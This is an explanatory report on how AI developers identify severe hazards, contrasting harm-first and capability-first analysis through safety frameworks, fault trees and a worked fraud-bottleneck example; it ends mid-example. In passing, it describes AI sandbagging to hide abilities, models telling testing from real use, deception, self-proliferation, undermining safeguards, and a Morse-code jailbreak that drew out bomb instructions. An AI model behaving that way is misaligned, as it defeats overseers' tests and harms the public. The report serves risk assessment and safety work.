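# Capability-first and threat-model-first approaches to identifying AI hazards

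## Two directions for finding hazards

AI companies try to identify in advance which severe harms their models could cause, so that they know what to test for and when to add safeguards. They do this from two directions. In a threat-model-first approach, they start from a harm, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, and work back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. In a capability-first approach, they start from what a model can do, or may soon be able to do, and work out what harms could follow.

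Both approaches can identify the same hazard. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a safety policy the company revised in April 2026, is built around a list of catastrophes to prevent. One is the automated discovery and exploitation of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about) in popular software, causing mass casualties or heavy financial losses. Meta works back from that outcome to an ability to watch for, which is reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code.

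Anthropic discovered much the same ability by testing a model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to a limited group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that the model’s skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, and that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks.

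The two approaches partly overlap. Anthropic had already listed cyber operations as an area to watch, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the research organisation METR. Testing identified the particular ability and showed that it had emerged.

### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. High voltage in a locked substation and high voltage in a playground are the same hazard but very different risks. Sources on AI differ slightly in what they count as a hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining a hazard as a property, condition or state that can cause harm, as distinct from an event. The *International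 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts events and activities as hazards. On ISO's definition, a model's skill at writing exploits is the hazard, and a break-in is an event it may lead to. This definition is more convenient for discussing how people came to notice the skill.

The models discussed here are *general-purpose*, meaning that they can perform many kinds of task and have no single intended use. A *capability* is something such a model can do when someone prompts and equips it properly. A test that allows fewer attempts or worse tools than real users will have can therefore miss a capability. A *propensity* is something the model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a working exploit but refuse nearly every request for one. An *affordance* is something the model's setting allows, such as using tools, accessing the internet or interacting with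 many users. Meta counts a move from a closed service to an open release as a gain in affordances, even if the model itself doesn't change. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' safety policies focus on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances less systematically.

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, against what target and with what help from an AI model. A *threat scenario* is one path to a harmful outcome, described in enough detail to test. In Meta's scenario for the zero-day outcome, AI finds and exploits flaws that teams of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. It does this with much less money or time than anyone would need without frontier AI.

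*Uplift* is how much a model helps someone towards an outcome, compared with what they could do without it. Measuring it always requires a baseline, which can be quite specific. For example, OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical threats, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help to a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI's rule sets a *capability threshold*, a level of capability that triggers further tests or safeguards. Such thresholds are central to most *safety frameworks*, the published policies in which developers explain how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models.

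### Fault trees and event trees

Both directions are older than AI safety. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides safety analysis methods into deductive and inductive.

In a deductive analysis, the analyst assumes that the system has failed in a particular way and works out what could have caused the failure. Vesely and colleagues compare this to the work of Sherlock Holmes and to an inquiry into the sinking of the Titanic. Their main subject, fault tree analysis, is deductive. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, lists below it the immediate causes that could produce it, alone or together, and does the same for each cause until the branches end in basic faults such as a stuck valve.

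In an inductive analysis, the analyst supposes that a fault or other initiating event has occurred and works out what could follow. An event tree, for instance, might start with a burst pipe in a power station. The tree forks according to whether each safeguard works or fails, and every branch ends in a final state of the plant, harmless or not. Inductive methods therefore help analysts discover which failures are possible, while deductive methods explain how an already identified failure could happen.

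A small circuit from the handbook illustrates the difference. Two amplifiers run in parallel, and each fails with probability 10⁻³. Vesely and colleagues apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an inductive method that lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. In 90% of failures, the amplifier fails "open" and the other keeps working. Another 5% are shorts, which disable both amplifiers. The remaining 5% are of various kinds, and the analysts conservatively assume that these also disable both. Each amplifier therefore contributes 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, and the probability that a single failure disables the system is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

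A fault tree for the same circuit would start from the dead output. Any of the disabling failures above could cause it, but so could both amplifiers failing open together, which has a probability of (0.9 × 10⁻³)², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, if they fail independently. The FMEA table omits this pair because it lists only single failures, though here the omission hardly changes the circuit's estimated failure probability.

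Engineers have not always used the two together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave the agency an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged it from using numerical risk analysis. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods instead, and fault trees became more widely used only after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986.

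*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI, describing fault trees as the "top-down" way to build a risk scenario and event trees as the "bottom-up" way. In this sense, threat-model-first work is deductive and capability-first work is inductive. The comparison is slightly inexact, because an engineer who asks what happens if a pipe bursts is starting from a fault, whereas a capability-first analysis might start from a model writing a working exploit, which may be exactly what its training rewarded. Vesely and colleagues allow for this, noting that the starting condition is a fault in safety studies but need not be one in other fields.

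Authors also disagree about how to classify some methods. The 1981 handbook lists FMEA as inductive, and engineers usually teach it as a forward method. Ziosi and colleagues call it "backward-chaining" and group it with the fishbone diagram, which starts from an event and works back to possible causes. The disagreement probably arises because an analyst who has written down a failure mode then looks both back for its causes and forward to its effects. Checking whether the analyst first wrote down the harm or something that might lead to it is safer than relying on the method's label.

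### Capability thresholds do not show the direction

A framework can contain many capability thresholds without having come from capability-first thinking. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and describes them as "informed by threat models".

Google DeepMind's thresholds describe capabilities, but the company derives them from harms. According to the passage METR quotes, it first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Under its policy, OpenAI mostly starts with a domain of capability, then develops a threat model of the severe harms that could arise from it and sets a threshold accordingly. It would be hard to tell from the finished thresholds alone where each company started.

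Developers set thresholds on capability because that is what they know how to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that companies have largely used capability thresholds "as a proxy for risk". US aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a threshold on risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under this guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold sets no limit on how often harm may occur, and Murray and colleagues object that it measures only the source of the risk.

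Regulation also encourages developers to define thresholds in terms of capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and they may also include propensities and risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company would therefore have good reason to publish capability thresholds even if it found all its hazards by working back from harms.

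### Finding, selecting and measuring

Much of the confusion clears up once finding a hazard, deciding whether to track it, and measuring how far a given model has progressed are treated as separate steps. The capability-first and threat-model-first approaches are two ways to do the first step. A developer can start from either a capability or a threat model, then apply the same tracking criteria and run the same tests.

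Meta identifies, selects and tests for hazards in separate steps. It holds workshops with experts to identify outcomes and scenarios, applies four written criteria to choose which of them enter the framework, and runs evaluations to measure a model against the scenarios. A catastrophic harm that unfolds gradually may fail the criteria, in which case Meta leaves it to other safety processes.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduces "Research Categories" for areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. These include sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and autonomous replication. OpenAI has already identified these hazards, so their absence from its tracked list is not evidence that its search method missed them.

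Measuring a known hazard can also look like discovering a new one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. This was important news about the model, but the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already tracked cybersecurity, so the evaluations measured a hazard the company had identified well before.

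The word "evaluation" can also cause confusion. In AI, it usually means a test of a model. In ISO's scheme, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, risk identification comes first, risk analysis then estimates how large a risk is, and risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria for what is acceptable. Most AI evaluations therefore belong to ISO's analysis stage.

In practice, searching for hazards and measuring them overlap. Bengio and colleagues place "capability-driven assessments" under risk identification, describing them as tests of whether models possess specific dangerous capabilities. Someone must think of a specific capability before testing for it, so such a test is more measurement than search. Open-ended testing, by contrast, can reveal an ability, or a combination of abilities, that nobody had listed.

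"Threat-model-first" and "capability-first" are descriptive labels, and developers use their own terms. Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about preparing for "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", and OpenAI (2026) still describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The phrase "threat modelling" doesn't show which direction a developer started from, because people who start from a capability write threat models too. OpenAI named its Research Categories while it was still developing threat models for them, and Meta, despite its emphasis on outcomes, also runs threat-modelling exercises to see whether a model's new capabilities bring novel risks.

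## Working back from a harm to the capabilities it needs

Meta's framework contains one of the most explicit published accounts of threat-model-first work. Meta first chooses the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then writes threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and works out which capabilities and propensities a model would need to play a part in them. Finally, it tests its models for those capabilities and propensities.

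Fraud illustrates the whole procedure well because most people know roughly how it works. One of Meta's outcomes is large-scale casualties or heavy financial losses from fraud, extortion and scams on a much larger scale than today's.

### Outcomes and the paths to them

The three outcomes Meta lists under cybersecurity are the scam outcome, the zero-day outcome, and a fall in the cost or difficulty of highly damaging cyberattacks. Meta also lists three chemical and biological outcomes, which differ in how dangerous the weapon is and how skilled its makers are. They range from people with little skill obtaining known, medium-impact weapons to well-resourced experts developing biological weapons with new properties.

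Meta starts from outcomes because it considers them "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) assesses the model Muse Spark against the framework's scenarios. Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) applied the same chemical and biological outcomes and scenarios to a successor. Because these stayed the same, readers can compare the two models directly. In cybersecurity, Meta had rated the first model's risk "moderate or lower", but it could not rule out that the second model's risk had reached "high" before safeguards were applied.

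Three months is a short test of stability, though, and Meta's list of outcomes does change. In the April 2026 revision, Meta added loss of control as a domain and named two areas for further research: nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that operates physical machinery. Meta also accepts that a new model capability could lead it to add an outcome. Some outcomes have a capability built into their wording. In the zero-day outcome, the harms are casualties and financial losses, while "automated discovery" describes how AI would cause them. The argument for stability is therefore strongest for the harms themselves, because people will want to prevent mass deaths whatever models can do.

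Meta's scam scenario covers schemes such as phishing, impersonation and "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends someone online, then persuades them to hand over their savings. AI might choose the targets, write the messages, keep up the relationships, coordinate accounts across platforms and move the money. To fit the scenario, the scams must grow significantly and need much less money or time to run than they could without frontier AI. Meta withholds the full list of steps in its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security, so outsiders can't check whether any steps are missing.

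xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published the outline of one path. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a bioweapon attack runs from ideation through design and building to testing. The attackers then learn from the results and revise the design, repeating the cycle until they release the weapon. Even such a general outline is useful, because it makes clear that a model that helps only with design leaves attackers with several steps still to complete.

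Murray and colleagues build their paths much as an engineer builds a fault tree, splitting the harmful event into steps until an expert could estimate the chance of each one. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that would count the same failure twice.

It is difficult to decide when to stop splitting a harm into smaller steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but each split commits the analyst to particular methods and will leave out some real ones. For example, an analyst who divides laundering into opening bank accounts and converting cryptocurrency has left out gift cards. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate separate steps, so the combined estimate may not describe any coherent attack.

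### Actors, targets and the baseline

The same path can be easy for one attacker and impossible for another, so the analyst has to specify who is attacking whom. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of actors, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. To reduce the number, they favoured combinations with historical precedents and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, but they kept a few novel ones.

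The choice of actor can change which capabilities matter. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. They assume that the official is worried only about insiders, developers who already work at these sites. General programming skill is then no longer a critical capability, because the attackers already have it. Researching the target from outside is no longer critical either. An insider might lack the ability to move from one computer to others across the network while still running malicious code, so Gekker, Segal and colleagues choose to test this capability.

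Google DeepMind brings the actor in earlier than Meta does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) borrows the cybersecurity practice of describing attackers and their motives, then considers what frontier AI would let those attackers do, which paths to harm are most plausible, and how much damage each would cause. Its stated aim is to find plausible ways powerful AI capabilities could cause harm, so it considers capabilities from the start, whereas Meta has already fixed the outcome by this stage. Both companies end up with a description of a path to harm and a capability to test for. Estimating the damage from each path also helps DeepMind decide how robust its safeguards need to be.

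The analyst next needs a baseline, an estimate of what the attackers could achieve without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that published biological thresholds are mostly variations on one test. Developers ask whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an available resource.

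Murray and colleagues use a baseline that assumes little or no use of AI. They estimate it from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and experts then review the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasoning for those three. The expert objected to all three. The evidence is weak because the test had only one reviewer, but it suggests that a specialist in this field can recognise a badly wrong baseline.

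Meta uses two baselines. In its cyber scenarios, the baseline is what attackers could feasibly do without frontier AI. In its definition of an uplift study, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The second baseline isolates what a new model adds, but it can hide gains that accumulate across models. If each of five successive models makes a criminal group 15% more productive than the last, no single study will find more than a 15% gain, yet the group's output will have doubled (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

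### Finding the step that limits the harm

Once the analyst has a path and a baseline, they can look for the steps where a model's help would make the most difference. For the scam scenario, Meta studies current fraud with internal and external experts to identify the biggest bottlenecks, then considers which emerging AI capabilities could plausibly remove them.

An invented example shows why bottlenecks matter so much. Suppose that each month a group of fraudsters can contact 5,000 people, win the trust of 100, collect money from 400 and launder the proceeds for 300. Every fraud has to go through all four steps, so the group can complete only as many as its most limited step allows:

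completed frauds = min(5,000, 100, 400, 300) = 100

Now suppose the group starts using a model that multiplies its trust-building by 50. The group could then win over all 5,000 people it contacts each month, but it can still launder the money from only 300 of them, so it completes 300 frauds. The harm has tripled, as it would have with a model that only tripled the group's trust-building.

| Monthly capacity | Without the model | Trust-building × 50 | Laundering × 10 as well |
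|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Win trust | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Collect money | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Launder proceeds | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| **Completed frauds** | **100** | **300** | **400** |

Laundering is now the limit, so it is the capability to track next. One enabling capability Meta gives for this scenario is moving money through chains of bank accounts, payment services and cryptocurrency wallets while evading controls, with little human help. Before the group had help with trust-building, automated laundering would have added nothing, because there were only 100 victims' payments to launder. Now that the group has that help, automated laundering raises the total from 300 to 400, and collecting money becomes the limit. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may be below the level of concern on its own but not in combination with another.

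Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts as bait to find targets for gift-card fraud. Reaching more people wouldn't help the invented group, because it can't win the trust of most of those it already contacts. A quick gift-card scam may need much less trust, so finding targets could be its main constraint. The analyst has to learn from real fraud operations which step is the limit, because the arithmetic only shows the consequences of that limit.

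The example also treats each step as a fixed monthly capacity, as if staff hours were the only constraint. Suppose instead that the group persuades 2% of the people it contacts, however many it contacts. Doubling the contacts would then double the frauds, until the group reached its laundering limit. Murray and colleagues model an attack's success as a series of probabilities, so improving any step can raise the overall chance of success. An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of limit may track the wrong capability.

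The fraud group can also adapt by moving staff to laundering once a model does most of the trust-building, so the ceiling of 300 may rise. A model could cut the group's costs without increasing its number of frauds, and lower costs may attract new groups. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attackers, and how often each one tries, separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds.

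They also describe a method that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used to analyze cyberattacks. It counts any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total estimated resources as a bottleneck, so several steps can qualify at once. Researchers then measure how much AI reduces the resources each bottleneck requires. If laundering took 15% of the fraudsters' budget, an analyst using this rule would track it before it became the limiting step.

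Sometimes the main obstacle to causing a harm is something a model can't supply. Meta judges that access to materials limits nuclear risk more than access to expert knowledge does, which is one reason it treats nuclear weapons as a research area for now.

xAI uses bottlenecks mainly to decide where to put safeguards. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify "critical steps" on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, and it uses filters to block conversations that would help someone through them. At the end of 2025 it was still looking for equivalent steps in cyberattacks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) keeps the general approach of finding the critical steps in major scenarios and adding layers of safeguards around them.

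### Turning capabilities into tests

Meta defines enabling capabilities as those "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". Most scenarios need several, and testing them all equally would waste effort. Gekker and colleagues recommend prioritizing capabilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. In the fraud example, trust-building would qualify because it would both remove a bottleneck and increase the scale of the attack.

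Developers can rarely test the harm itself. As Shah and colleagues point out, nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help. So developers use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions, practical tasks for an AI agent, or trials in which people attempt a difficult task with and without the model. For each proxy, they have to assume how closely success on the test corresponds to success at the real task.

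Meta tests for its two other cyber outcomes in stages. It begins with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. For each category of challenge, it estimates the chance that the model will succeed at least once in ten attempts. If that chance is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" and doesn't need to run more realistic tests. If the chance is 75% or higher in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and won't deploy it in that setting until those tests are complete.

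This first stage is deliberately sensitive. A model that solves a challenge on 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). An unreliable model can therefore trigger further testing, which makes sense when attackers can keep trying until something works.

The harder tests more closely resemble the scenarios. One result that would confirm a "high" rating for damaging cyberattacks in general is breaking into a simulated corporate network and completing the attack without setting off standard alarms. For zero-day vulnerabilities, one such result is a working demonstration that an AI agent can exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

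The scam scenario has no such published figures. Meta says it will design a test and set a threshold for each capability that could remove a bottleneck. The summary scorecard in the April Muse Spark report covers only some of the tests. It includes a score for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information) but none for moving money. If real fraud resembles the invented example, the social engineering score would become less informative as models got better at social engineering, and a laundering test would become more useful.

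For chemical and biological weapons, Meta did report bottleneck scores. Muse Spark scored 66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for operational execution. An unnamed open model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0, so Muse Spark was clearly ahead only on chemical threats. Even though a comparable open model existed, Meta couldn't rule out that releasing Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute materially to its scenarios, and it rated the model "high" before adding safeguards.

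### Outcome-based thresholds

The last step is to decide how much help from a model is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes two alternatives to capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. An *outcome-based threshold* lists intolerable outcomes and scenarios that could produce them, and the developer tests whether a model could enable one of those scenarios. The Forum considers this a promising compromise because it connects what developers can measure with the harm they want to prevent.

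The Forum was describing Meta's original framework, which tested whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta's April 2026 revision made "substantially contribute" the main standard. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor, and uniquely enables it only if it is an essential controlling factor. Meta keeps the stricter wording for one route to its "critical" rating.

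The change makes it easier for a model to reach the threshold. In the fraud example, the model is clearly a material factor in the 200 additional frauds. It is much harder to argue that the model is essential, because the group might have achieved the same increase by hiring more people. Meta also softened the consequences of reaching a threshold. It changed the instruction for a "high" rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a "critical" rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

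"Substantially" is still vague. Shah and colleagues have the same difficulty with the word "meaningfully" in a threshold about increasing an amateur's ability to cause harm. Anyone designing a test first has to decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons to include, and Shah and colleagues expect this to take an enormous amount of threat modelling.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want any arguments about the threshold to happen before testing begins. In their insider example, one possible threshold is whether the system can write malicious code that moves through the network and is very likely to evade standard security software. This is far easier to determine than whether a model "substantially contributes" to an attack on infrastructure.

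The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) uses the term "enabling capability thresholds" for the points at which a system could enable serious harm unless developers add safeguards. Developers can't test continuously, so a model might cross such a threshold between rounds of testing. Shah and colleagues describe the common precaution of setting an alert at a lower capability level, to leave time to prepare safeguards.

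### Fewer false alarms, but only for listed harms

Working back from a harm gives each test a clear purpose. If a model fails at a step that attackers need, the developer has a specific reason to think the model adds little to the danger. If it succeeds, the steps leading to the harm show where safeguards would help. In the fraud example, safeguards might include better checks by banks, since laundering limits the total to 300.

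The approach can also prevent false alarms over high test scores. In the April assessment, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on a single attempt, but it completed none of the ten attack scenarios in another test, CyScenarioBench. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular similarly found that the model could help a skilled operator with narrow tasks but couldn't combine its skills into effective multi-step operations. Irregular judged that the model did not materially change the threat.

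The results for the next model were harder to interpret. According to the Muse Spark 1.1 report, the Cybench score rose to 92.9%, while the CyScenarioBench score rose only from zero to 0.5%. Meta nevertheless declined to rule out a "high" rating before safeguards. Caution was reasonable, because Meta was also offering the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. A developer that works from threat scenarios can discount a high score on isolated tasks, but it doesn't have to when the evidence is mixed.

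This method depends on the initial list of outcomes. If Meta had not thought of large-scale fraud, it would have had no reason to study fraud's bottlenecks or test for laundering. Missing one of the ways a listed outcome could happen causes a similar but smaller problem. If fraudsters found a way to take payments that needed no laundering, the 300 limit would no longer apply, and an analyst watching only for better laundering would not notice.

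Meta acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". xAI says the uses of its models are too many and growing too fast to anticipate comprehensively. Gekker and colleagues say that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the list as testing proceeds.

Most developers have published little about how they would identify previously unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for such risks, because they relied on predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so some may be searching more widely than their frameworks suggest.

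## Working forward from a capability to the harms it enables

In capability-first work, the analyst starts by listing what a model can do, or may soon be able to do, rather than by listing harms. They measure these abilities as fully as possible, then ask who could use each one, against what, and with which tools and permissions. The answers suggest candidate harms. For each harm that still looks plausible, the analyst builds a threat model, much as they would if they had started from the harm.

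Some published versions of this procedure focus mainly on listing capabilities, and others on how to rank them.

### Listing what a model can do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Its contributors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Capability | What a model with this capability could do |
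|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit vulnerabilities, and avoid detection inside a network |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones |
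| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to setbacks |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and behave differently in each |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money and run many other AI systems |

Shevlane and colleagues focused on extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They left out many generally useful abilities, including browsing the internet and understanding text, although they accepted that these could also contribute. Without this limit, the list would have covered nearly everything a model does. But the limit also shows that they already had harms in mind, and "weapons acquisition" is especially hard to think of without first thinking of a weapon.

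OpenAI lists the capabilities it tracks and also writes threat models for them. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes each as having good and bad uses. Cybersecurity, for example, covers help with both defence and attack. OpenAI also lists the safeguards each capability level would require.

Starting from the capability makes the most difference for AI self-improvement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. More productive researchers don't directly hurt anyone, but OpenAI is concerned that AI research could speed up so much that new risks would appear faster than the company could identify and reduce them. Someone working back from deaths or financial losses might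 never reach this capability unless they had already listed loss of control over AI as an outcome.

Alongside the Tracked Categories, OpenAI has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. Sandbagging causes no direct harm, but a model that hides what it can do makes every other test less reliable. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true performance. The nuclear category is closer to a harm than to a capability, since OpenAI defines it as the ability to help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat.

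A capability can go on the list before any model has it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers test earlier models and small experimental ones, then forecast what the next large model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its current categories in April 2025, it said that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had therefore described the danger at least sixteen months before it had a model that could pose it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework after Astra neared this threshold.

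Researchers can also build the list from a general description of AI systems, instead of from abilities that already worry them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into four kinds of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is its knowledge of subjects such as biochemistry or human psychology. Affordances include its inputs, configuration and surroundings. Impact domains are the parts of the world it could harm, including individuals, society and the biosphere.

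Each of these categories branches through four more levels: groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the upper levels fully, but they offer the individual hazards only as illustrations, so assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. They can borrow from older fields. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, has an entry for phishing. An assessor could consider how AI would change phishing and add personalised, automated phishing under the model's knowledge of psychology.

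This taxonomy is only partly capability-first, because its fourth category, impact domains, covers where harms end up. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing paths forward from the first three categories and backward from the fourth, then checking each set against the other. They also call the taxonomy "top-down", meaning that they derived it from general principles. Murray and colleagues use the same term for fault trees, which begin with a harm.

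### Finding the limit of an ability

The next step is to measure the abilities on the list, which testers can easily underestimate. *Elicitation* means drawing out the full extent of what a model can do, for example by trying different prompts, giving it better tools or allowing it more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may just not have found the right approach. Wisakanto and colleagues expect such under-elicitation to be the norm, and point out that tests can therefore establish only a lower limit on what a model can do.

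Bad luck can also mislead testers. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 3% of attempts. A developer that runs 30 independent tests has about a 40% chance of seeing no successes (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), while attackers who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30. Better prompts or tools might also raise the success rate, and repeating the tests with the original prompt would not reveal that.

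*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The model presumably had the knowledge all along, so a developer that took its refusals as evidence that it lacked the knowledge would have misjudged both its capabilities and its safeguards.

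Developers also have to repeat the measurements. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals during training and again after release, when people start using the model in unexpected ways. They want developers to monitor what users do and design new tests around it, so that behaviour nobody thought to list can be added later. OpenAI releases models so often that it relies partly on automated tests, which it checks with occasional deeper studies.

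### Adding people, tools and access

A measured capability is a hazard only if there is a way for it to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. The analyst then doesn't have to predict who the attackers will be, but still has to consider what they could contribute, because a user can supply some of the missing capabilities or hire other people to supply them. For example, a model that can't plan an operation may be harmless when a novice uses it but very useful to an experienced planner.

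The shortcut also assumes that the model does something well. Wisakanto and colleagues also consider hazards that come from a model doing something badly, and are especially interested in combinations of the two. An AI agent might be excellent at carrying out a plan but poor at noticing its side effects, and testing only for strong abilities would miss the weakness.

Wisakanto and colleagues work through a long list of aspects using what they call "bottleneck analysis". In Meta's fraud analysis, a bottleneck is the step that currently limits the harm. Here, the assessor treats each aspect of the system in turn as if it were the bottleneck, imagines it rising to its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what new harms become possible. The assessor then considers aspects in pairs. Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to check one by one, so for these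 the assessor relies on threats that people have already described or imagined. In one example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system together enable an attack plan that would be impossible with only two of them.

Privileged access is an affordance, and OpenAI's judgement of Astra also depended on affordances, since the company concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, particularly when AI agents use them. Many classification or quality-control tools are of less concern. A specialised tool that once required an expert could become easier to misuse if a general-purpose model can operate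 it.

### An example: tens of thousands of conversations

Suppose a developer finds that a new model can keep up 40,000 long personal conversations at once. It remembers what each person said weeks ago, adapts to their moods and writes in a consistent voice. A score for conversational quality would probably not cause alarm, since most people can manage one such conversation.

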